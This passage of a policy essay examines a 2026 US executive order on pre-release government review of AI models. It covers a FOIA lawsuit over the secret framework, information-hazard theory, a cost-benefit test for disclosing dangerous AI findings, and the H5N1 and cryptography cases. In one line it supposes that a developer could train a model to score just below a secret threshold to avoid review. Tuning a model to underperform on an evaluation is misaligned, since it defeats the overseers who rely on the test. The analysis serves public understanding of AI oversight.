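The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The period ends at that first release to selected organizations, so the public may have to wait longer than the common shorthand "30 days before release" suggests. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's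 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a bank or a power company might get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limits only how Section 3 may be interpreted, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The order also cites no statute as its basis, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". A truly voluntary scheme may not need one, but the omission would matter much more if the government could in practice stop a release.

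The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The Service noted that a federal standards agency's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which predate the order, made no provision for public transparency either.

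### Licensing in practice

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau, which administers export controls, had invoked an existing authority that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first, for a group of trusted partners whose names and selection criteria remain secret. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Around the same time, without any public order, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

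This is the main reason critics regard the voluntary system as licensing in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already described the order as "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), whose full title refers to the order's "mandatory implications". In October, the national security law site Lawfare used the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the title of an article about it.

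The argument is strong, but the June directive alone does not prove it. The bureau acted before the framework existed, so it cannot have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join, and it withdrew the controls after 18 days. In an ordinary licensing system, releasing a product without permission is an offense, and nothing public suggests that it is one here. But a developer deciding in August whether to take part knew that the government could shut down a model within hours, which makes it hard to call the choice free. VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models also supports the argument, although he does not say what legal power officials used.

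### The framework nobody published

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and declined to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An unnamed White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark matters because the June order classified the benchmark and threshold but not the framework.

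Most of what the public knows comes from people whom officials or companies briefed. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several such sources, reported that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Employees would have limited access, and Protect Democracy takes this to mean the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

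That last request makes sense, since a test of an early version may provide little information about the final one. But the review could then miss months of internal use, the period in which California and New York require confidential summaries.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without access, allied governments and researchers have to guess at the rest of the framework. In a September letter, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Semafor. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs because smaller and open-source developers mostly could not see the rules, The Next Web reported. This complaint is weaker for open-source developers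 if the framework does exclude their models, though they may still want to become trusted partners.

### Protect Democracy's request

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had also called for.

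The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order production of the records by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group does not seek classified information and that its requests exclude the benchmarks and thresholds. On September 15, the parties filed a joint report that narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

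On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office withheld everything it had found, a total of 30 records and 60 pages. The refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had to supply an index that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account from a small site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, lists the contents:

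| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

According to the index, officials were clearing partners for access to a covered model by June 25, more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so after the lawsuit began. The government said it drew the list of partners from confidential customer lists companies had submitted. That suggests that a lab proposes customers and officials approve them, much as a licensing office does. The only record the government cited for the legal authority was a draft of an order whose final version names no statute.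 The index describes no record as the terms for GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its November 6 article. Until a judge rules, the exemptions remain the government's claims about records that outsiders cannot read.

### What the four exemptions cover

Exemption 1 protects information that an official has properly classified under an executive order. The National Cyber Director's office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches none of the three levels in Executive Order 13526, which are damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage, though this may only be loose drafting.

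The official's remark in August poses a greater difficulty because it implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or perhaps someone classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows this if the government has not already released the information to the public, but the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must direct the decision on each document or personally take part in it. If the framework was classified from the start, then everyone who read it at the August 4 meeting should have had a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Some staff at the largest labs probably have clearances. Still, a judge could reasonably ask when the government classified the seven pages, who made the decision, and who had seen them by then.

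Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The Justice Department keeps a table of such statutes, including one that protects foreign governments' sensitive information. In this case, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting what they share. The act covers technical signs of an attack or a vulnerability, and measures to defend against them. An email that names a trusted partner doesn't fit that description well. The framework fits even less well, because the government wrote it and gave it to companies, while the act protects information that companies give to the government. The act's protections were due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress renewed them, but the deadline probably matters little to these records because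 the act continues to protect information shared before a lapse.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, which is why the customer lists matter. Exemption 5 covers memos within or between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation before a decision, and legal advice. These fit the draft order well, because officials need to be able to ask the Justice Department's lawyers whether a plan is legal without publishing every doubt. They fit the finished framework less well, because officials had already made their decision and shown the result to companies with interests of their own. The government's best argument for withholding the framework is the presidential communications privilege, which, unlike the deliberative privilege, can cover final documents.

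In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified Obama directive on global development. The judge held that the presidential communications privilege did not protect a directive that officials had distributed widely outside the White House. The case is a useful precedent for Protect Democracy if the framework is also unclassified, but it helps little if the framework is properly classified.

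### The case for a secret threshold

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it announced that a model becomes covered when it can complete a certain set of attacks on a certain kind of network, a foreign intelligence service would learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously and which ones it may not be testing for. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score just below the threshold. Public test tasks could also end up in training data, so a high score might show only that the model had seen the answers.

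Publishing the names of trusted partners raises a milder version of the same problem. An organization with early access to an unreleased model is an obvious target for anyone who wants to steal the model or learn how it works. A complete list would also show which parts of the country's infrastructure had not received early help.

None of this explains why the public cannot see the rules for the review. Secret rules cause problems for Congress and companies, and Protect Democracy points out that courts also cannot review an action they cannot identify, and that the public cannot tell whether officials chose partners for good reasons or as a favor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI to banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison works for the rules but less well for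 the tests, since bank supervisors also keep some of their methods and findings private.

### Working law and its limits

American courts call the internal reasoning that an agency applies to the public its "working law". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered memos from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. In the memos, the board's top lawyer explained whether to bring a case. The Court held that Exemption 5 did not protect memos declining to bring one. The worker or employer who had complained had no further recourse, so these memos were in effect final decisions. The Court treated them as working law and reasoned that Congress had passed FOIA partly out of an aversion to secret law. Memos in favor of bringing a case stayed private because they only began a process that would continue before the board.

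The same reasoning might apply to AI. If officials tell a developer that a proposed customer may not have early access to a model, that customer has no obvious place to appeal. The government can answer that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so cannot be law, and it can cite the disclaimer in the June order. The strength of this answer depends on whether developers can refuse in practice, so the export-control action of June 12 matters to the FOIA case as well as to the argument about licensing.

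Even if the framework is working law, the doctrine alone probably would not require the release of any of the 60 pages. *Sears* concerned Exemption 5, so the doctrine does not apply to the emails, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4. The draft order came before the decision it discusses, and *Sears* left such documents protected unless officials later adopted their reasoning as policy. The government also claims Exemptions 1 and 3 for the framework, and it needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds. FOIA's exemptions apply to the whole act, including its requirement to publish rules, so an agency can lawfully keep a properly classified rule secret.

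The case may therefore depend on whether the framework is properly classified. A judge can read the document in private to decide, but courts give substantial weight to an agency's explanation of how disclosure would harm national security. Congress could take a different approach, as it did for secret court rulings on surveillance.

### What could be published at little risk

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The National Cyber Director's office claimed that it could not separate anything in the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of the framework, which, according to Axios, was supposed to set out requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, as well as the arrangements for trusted partners. Some of those passages, such as details of how the government stores a model, might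 help a thief, but a clause that says who owns the test results would not.

The government could publish the legal authority for the review with almost no risk to national security, because naming a statute would not reveal anything to an adversary about a cipher or a test. Publishing it would make the program easier to challenge in court, but that would not endanger national security, and Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

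The government could disclose its procedure almost as safely. It could state which officials take part, what a developer must hand over, when the 30 days begin and what happens if they run out before the review is finished. The last point matters most to a company with a release date. The limit protects the developer if the review ends when the time runs out, but it means very little if officials can ask for more time and the developer doesn't dare refuse. The public version of the order does not settle this.

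The government could also say whether a developer can appeal a designation, and to whom. Executive Order 13526 lets people who hold classified information challenge its classification, but such a challenge would not settle whether the NSA was right that a model crossed the threshold. The June order creates no enforceable rights against the government and mentions no appeal. Publishing the framework's appeals process, if it has one, would reassure companies, and if it has none, Congress should know that when it decides whether to write the system into law.

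Publishing the test tasks, the threshold and individual scores would carry much more risk, and Protect Democracy has not asked for the benchmarks or the threshold. Deciding what to disclose about the trusted partners is harder. The government could publish the selection criteria and state whether foreign governments are eligible without identifying potential targets. The partners' names might have to stay secret at least until the model's general release, when partners would no longer have access that others lack.

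The one good objection to releasing even the harmless parts is that unclassified facts can reveal classifiable information when combined. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify such collections. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their release dates are public. If the government published the dates of its reviews, an observer could match them to delayed releases and work out which models had worried the NSA. The objection applies to dates and case counts, but hardly to a statute or an appeals procedure, which are the same for every model.

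Executive Order 13526 already calls for officials to put classified information in a classified addendum, whenever practicable, when it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The June order makes a similar division, with a classified benchmark in one paragraph and a framework that it does not classify in the next.

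## Information hazards and delayed release

California's Legislature and the White House office that withheld the federal framework gave much the same reason for secrecy, that publication could help somebody do harm. Sometimes it clearly could, but the risk is usually much greater for some parts of a document than for others, and it can decrease over time.

### How true information does harm

The usual term for this danger, "information hazard", comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A confidential filing that contains such information is therefore already a hazard if it might leak.

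Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a suitably prepared person can work them out. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. In an attention hazard, the information is already public, but someone makes it more dangerous by pointing to it. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a government that talks mainly about its worst weaknesses shortens that search.

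Idea hazards have probably become more serious since 2011, because a capable AI model can help a less prepared person work out the details. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to share this worry. They wrote in their December statement that they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

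Bostrom catalogues the harms but leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Almost any detailed document about a frontier model creates some risk, so an official who calls one an information hazard under Bostrom's definition will usually be right, but will still need a further reason to withhold it.

### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) starts from a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on computer security in their arguments. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that an attacker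 could easily do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides had borrowed too freely. Publication can help both attackers and defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe list what determines who gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery themselves or cannot understand and apply it. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have known of the problem, if publication brings more people to work on it, and above all if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

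Software flaws meet most of these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear engineering meets the criteria even less well, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

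Researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognizing each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up.

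Since 2020, AI models have become good at finding flaws in software and mathematics, which complicates the argument over publication. A flaw that a model finds may be easy to patch, like those human researchers find, but no patch removes the model's ability to find such flaws. A single filing may describe both the flaw and the ability, and there can be a good case for publishing one but not the other.

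Shevlane and Dafoe also make two points that regulators could use. First, they reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result anyway. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A regulator already has to think this way because its rules apply to every developer. Second, they deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, including civilian control over science and the ability to hold laboratories accountable. Publishing something may therefore still be right even if it would harm security on balance.

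### A test for each part of a finding

Splitting a dangerous finding into four parts, which a company or agency can release separately, helps in weighing the two considerations against each other. Suppose evaluators discover that a model can take over a common type of industrial control system. The first part is the existence of the finding. The second is its severity, such as how many factories use the system and how much damage an attacker could do. The third is the method the evaluators used, including the prompts, the tools and the steps the model took. The fourth is which safeguards fail, such as filters that did not block the model or alarms that did not go off. In Bostrom's terms, existence and severity are mostly idea or attention hazards, and the method and failed safeguards are mostly data hazards.

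A simple test is to publish part of a finding if its scrutiny value exceeds the added chance of an attack multiplied by the loss the attack would cause. Scrutiny value is the benefit of letting outsiders check the finding, question the company or regulator about it, and correct mistakes. The added chance is a net figure, so if publication prompts defenders to act and makes an attack less likely overall, that part passes the test even if nobody would learn anything about the regulator from it.

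The numbers in this example are invented. An attack would cost $10 billion, and each part has a scrutiny value of $5 million. The last column assumes that repairs cut the added risk from the method and the failed safeguards by a factor of 100.

| Part of the finding | Added chance of attack | Expected cost of publishing | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | 0.01 percentage points | $1 million | Publish | Already public |
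| How severe it is | 0.02 percentage points | $2 million | Publish | Already public |
| How the evaluators obtained it | 1 percentage point | $100 million | Withhold | $1 million: publish |
| Which safeguards fail | 0.5 percentage points | $50 million | Withhold | $0.5 million: publish |

The break-even point is an added chance of 0.05 percentage points, which is $5 million divided by $10 billion. Repairs therefore have to cut the method's risk at least twentyfold before release. A tenfold cut would still leave an expected cost of $10 million, twice the value of the scrutiny.

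Giving every part the same scrutiny value is a simplification. Legislators probably gain most from learning that a finding exists, because they then know what to ask about, while the method is useful mainly to specialists. Nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on a citizen's ability to judge a government, but the test can still show what value a position implies. In the example, a person who wants the method published before repairs has to believe that scrutiny of it is worth more than $100 million, and a person who wants to keep the finding's existence secret has to believe that the public's knowledge of it is worth less than $1 million. The second belief seems very hard to defend if the finding shaped a public agency's decision.

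The numbers would normally come from a company or agency with an interest in the result. An official who estimates the added chance of attack at one percentage point, when the true figure is a hundredth of that, can justify withholding nearly anything. But the test at least requires officials to state which part is dangerous and roughly how dangerous it is, so others can disagree.

### When an announcement points the way

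In the example, announcing a finding adds very little risk. That assumption is reasonable if attackers already suspect that the weakness exists, or if the announcement is too vague to guide them. But if the announcement leads a capable attacker to concentrate on one system instead of searching a hundred, it might add 0.2 percentage points of risk rather than 0.01. The expected cost would then rise to $20 million, and the company should keep even the existence of the finding secret until it has repaired the weakness.

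How much a disclosure helps attackers find a weakness depends on its wording. "Our model found a serious weakness in a control system" and "our model found a serious weakness in this control system" disclose the same event, but the second narrows the search much more. A regulator that wants the public to know about a finding can often choose the vaguer version, but defenders may not know what to do with a vague warning.

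Facts that do little harm alone can be harmful together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's public report names the type of system that failed and a regulator's report mentions the kind of mathematics involved. Each fact alone adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, or $1 million in expected cost, which is low enough to justify publishing it. Together they let an attacker reconstruct the method, which adds 0.5 points, or $50 million. The scrutiny value of publishing both is only $10 million, so they should not both be public.

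The remedy is to judge each new fact against what is already known. The first fact passes at a cost of $1 million. Once it is out, the second adds 0.49 points, or $49 million, and fails. The order therefore matters, because one publisher's release can make it harder for others to justify theirs. This is a problem when a developer reports to California, New York and the EU, since officials in each may not know what the others plan to release. A company could also be tempted to publish a harmless but unhelpful fact first, then refuse to release a useful one on the grounds that the combination is too risky.

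The risk that a fact could be dangerous in combination with others is a good reason to withhold particular facts, but officials can use it to justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might combine with some other fact. An official who gives this reason should be able to describe the dangerous combination, at least to someone with the authority to check.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced this problem a decade before AI developers did. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By 2011, two teams had found ways to make it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because flu affects them much as it affects humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

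The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions, which would disclose the hazard's existence and severity, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation in December 2011. The board reasoned that a flu pandemic could do harm on an unusually large scale, and that the benefits of publishing the full details did not outweigh that risk.

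Health officials and flu researchers in many countries needed to know the mutations to look for them in wild and farmed birds. Under the plan, the government would have had to build a system for sharing the details with only those people, because none existed. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing partial versions.

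On March 30, 2012, the board reconsidered revised versions of both papers. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some further clarification. The board found that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger public health or national security. It also cited new evidence suggesting that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance, and said that international cooperation against pandemics depended on countries sharing information freely. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

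The virus was as dangerous in March as it had been in December, but estimates of the risks and benefits of publication had changed. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, which lowered the estimated loss from an attack. The mutations' usefulness for surveillance raised the estimated value of publication. There was also no workable system for limited sharing, so withholding the details from attackers would have withheld them from many defenders too.

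A third of the board still disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper after seeing the same evidence. Under the test, such disagreement is probably to be expected when the possible loss is enormous. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion (another invented figure), an added chance of one in ten million has an expected cost of $100,000, and an added chance of one in ten thousand has an expected cost of $100 million. Nobody on the board could have told from the evidence which chance was closer to the truth. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that the meeting had been arranged to favor publication. Whether or not he was right, the choice of experts can easily decide a question like this one.

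AI developers' biological test results present the same difficulty. The human immune system cannot be repaired quickly, the possible loss is very large, and some of the people who could use the details to develop defenses work outside government. But officials can still weigh the four parts separately. Even at its most cautious, the H5N1 board never proposed hiding that the experiments had succeeded.

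### The cryptography announcements

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and released the methods in full. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept the methods behind the December weaknesses secret. Anthropic's choices in the two cases mostly make sense under the test.

The lattice attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack does not improve attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems and does not weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has some interest in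 public confidence in them. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that independent experts agreed with her on the main point. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected cryptographers, found that the new attack would need more computation than attacks already known against the current post-quantum standards.

So the added chance of an attack was close to zero, and the value of scrutiny was high. Organizations are now choosing systems that they will use for decades, and Anthropic wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Cryptographers could check the claim and argue about how much it mattered, and several promptly did. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from experts who pointed out that useful quantum computers are years away. The same reasoning applies to the HAWK and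 AES attacks that Anthropic published in July.

Even the lattice release attracted unwanted attention. Anthropic had shared the results privately with several cryptographers in November, and on November 26 *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The review group then put up a website that listed its members and promised a statement. Knodel, who thinks the system basically worked, observes that announcing a group meant to give calm advice itself fed the speculation. People took the existence of coordination as a sign of catastrophe. This is a mild form of Bostrom's point about suppression, and it is an argument for creating such groups before they have anything to review.

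The weaknesses in current systems are a harder case. The companies and governments disclosed that the finding existed and outlined its severity. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and expected it to remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin. This means the likely attackers are at the level of intelligence services, and it reassures people about their bank accounts without giving an intelligence service anything it can use.

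Withholding the method is the easiest decision to defend. Publication would probably help intelligence services most, because they have the mathematicians and computers to apply the method at once and may not have found it yet. The companies also pointed out that not all research labs are American, so researchers in another country may find the same weakness. That possibility makes publishing a little less harmful, but it is mainly a reason to fix the weakness quickly.

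Naming the weak algorithm would help defenders less than it usually does, because the recommended repair is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. The name would still help organizations that cannot move soon and have to choose a stopgap. The NSA addressed their situation in separate guidance, which told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods and suggested that larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve for a while. The guidance does not state that any of the unapproved methods is broken.

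Partial facts still accumulate. The public knows that the affected algorithms are in current use, that the lattice results are unrelated, and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and fix the problem. A reader can infer that the affected algorithms are probably among those the new standards replace. Each of these facts reassured some people but also shortened the list of candidates for the affected algorithms. The trade seems reasonable, since a competent foreign agency would have started with the same candidates anyway.

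Withholding the discovery dates is harder to justify. The exact timeline might show an adversary how long such a search takes, but publishing only the months of discovery and first report would probably let outsiders check that the companies reported promptly. An attack is unlikely to depend on knowing whether the discovery came in August or October.

The sequence of announcements also caused problems. When the three US agencies made their announcement on December 2, nobody outside could tell whether they meant the lattice results from two days before. The headline of Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, fairly describes the following day. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This was true of the public evidence, but the people with the evidence were not publishing it. Kobie (2026), in *Confused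 by warnings?*, reported that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government about whether the threat was immediate.

The disagreement may be only apparent. The NSA told the operators of sensitive networks to speed up at once, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A threat that is a few years away can require action today if replacement takes years and today's messages will still be sensitive. But the agencies could have explained this in one or two sentences on December 2, and they could also have stated that the discoveries were separate from the lattice research. Whitehouse did state this the next day, and the companies confirmed it two days after that, with no apparent harm. The test would have favored publishing both points from the start.

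Outsiders still have no way to check the finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog about the July attacks, explains what checking would involve. If an attack runs in a few hours, the discoverer can hand over the code, and anyone can see whether it recovers secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the proven theorem is the one that matters for security.

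A company could also demonstrate a complete attack without revealing the method, by solving a challenge that an outsider sets. That would confirm the discovery but also identify the algorithm. For now, the public has only the statements of two companies and of officials in two governments, and one government heard of the finding from the other. The officials have no obvious reason to invent a weakness, so the finding is very probably real. Its severity is less certain, because the companies and the governments all had reasons to keep the public calm.

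### How coordinated disclosure works

The usual method for releasing dangerous technical information in stages is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and agrees on a publication date. The company releases a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, has long used 45 days.

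Delaying publication of a flaw works mainly because of the deadline. If the researcher will publish on a fixed day regardless, the company has a strong reason to finish the repair by then. A company that controls the date can postpone the repair indefinitely, and its customers will not know that they are exposed. Eventual publication also lets outsiders check whether the company repaired the flaw properly and how long it took.

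Goldwasser considers responsible disclosure essential for cryptographic findings that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and put protections in place. But she opposes slowing down research, because adversaries would go on making similar discoveries. The arguments for keeping the methods secret therefore do not automatically support the administration's request that companies pause this line of work.

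The December case departs from the standard procedure in several ways. A mathematical weakness has no single manufacturer to notify. Thousands of organizations use the same algorithms, and telling all of them amounts to publishing. The companies instead told the US government, which took over the coordinator's role. But the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so unlike an ordinary coordinator, it may have an interest in leaving a weakness unfixed. Its call for faster replacement is good evidence that it did not want to keep this one secret, at least not for long.

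The other difference is that the companies' statement gives no date or event after which they will publish the methods, and no plan to publish them at all. Anyone who promises to release the methods "after the repair" would have to choose among several dates. The companies' own target is the first half of 2027, but President Trump's June order on encryption gave agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Depending on the date chosen, the delay could last months or almost a decade.

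A partial repair may not be enough to make publication safe. In the earlier example, the method became safe to publish once repairs had cut its risk twentyfold. If losses are spread evenly, that means 95% of the vulnerable systems have moved to post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse said that this encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. If that had removed 70% of the possible loss, the expected cost of publishing the method would fall from $100 million to $30 million, which is still too high. The true cost may be higher, because the organizations that move last are often hospitals, small utilities and old government systems, where an attack could do more damage than their share of traffic suggests.

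Unlike a patch for ordinary software, a patch for encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. If the December weakness affects encryption, releasing the method in 2031 could still expose secrets from 2026. If it affects only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, most of the danger ends when computers stop accepting the old signatures. The companies have not disclosed which kind of weakness it is, and the right delay could differ by many years depending on the answer. They could set a release date and keep it secret, but outsiders would then have no way to hold them to it.

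### Why delay works poorly for capabilities

Delay is much less useful when a filing describes what a model can do rather than a flaw the model has found. Suppose evaluators learn that a model can teach an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen or run a convincing telephone fraud. The developer can block those requests in its own product and then safely publish which of its old filters failed. But competitors will soon have models that can do the same things, so waiting will not lead to a time when the problem has been patched everywhere.

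OpenAI's staged rollout of GPT-2 over several months was an early example of delayed release, but people had no equivalent of a patch to install in the meantime. Shevlane and Dafoe are skeptical that warning society about fake text would solve the problem, because people who learn to distrust what they read may also start to distrust what is true. Software that detects AI-written text offers limited help, since attackers can train their models to evade it.

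Delaying release can still give others time to prepare. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The testers could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. But in August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. How long a delay remains useful depends mostly on how quickly other developers catch up, which the company holding the information does not control.

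Other developers' progress also changes the test. Once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, publishing a description of it adds little to the chance of an attack, even though the capability is as dangerous as before. A sensible rule might therefore be to release capability results when comparable models become widely available, without waiting for a repair, since a capability can't be repaired the way a flaw can. The H5N1 board's change of mind suggests also setting a fixed date for review, because estimates of danger can change in a few months while the danger itself stays the same. A developer that replaces its best model every few months could not reasonably object that such a review comes too soon. The method for eliciting a capability might still have to stay secret, since step-by-step instructions for getting a pathogen recipe out of one model may well work on the next.

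## Trade secrets and companies' willingness to share

Companies also resist publication because competitors could use what they file. Under US law, a government that publishes a trade secret may have to compensate the owner. Companies argue that they will tell regulators less if the public might read what they submit.

### Which facts about a model are trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a long-standing definition of a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it a chance at an advantage over competitors who lack it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, breaks the modern law into two requirements. The information must be secret, which means the company has to protect it and it can't already be public. It must also be valuable because it is secret, so that it would lose value if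 a competitor learned it.

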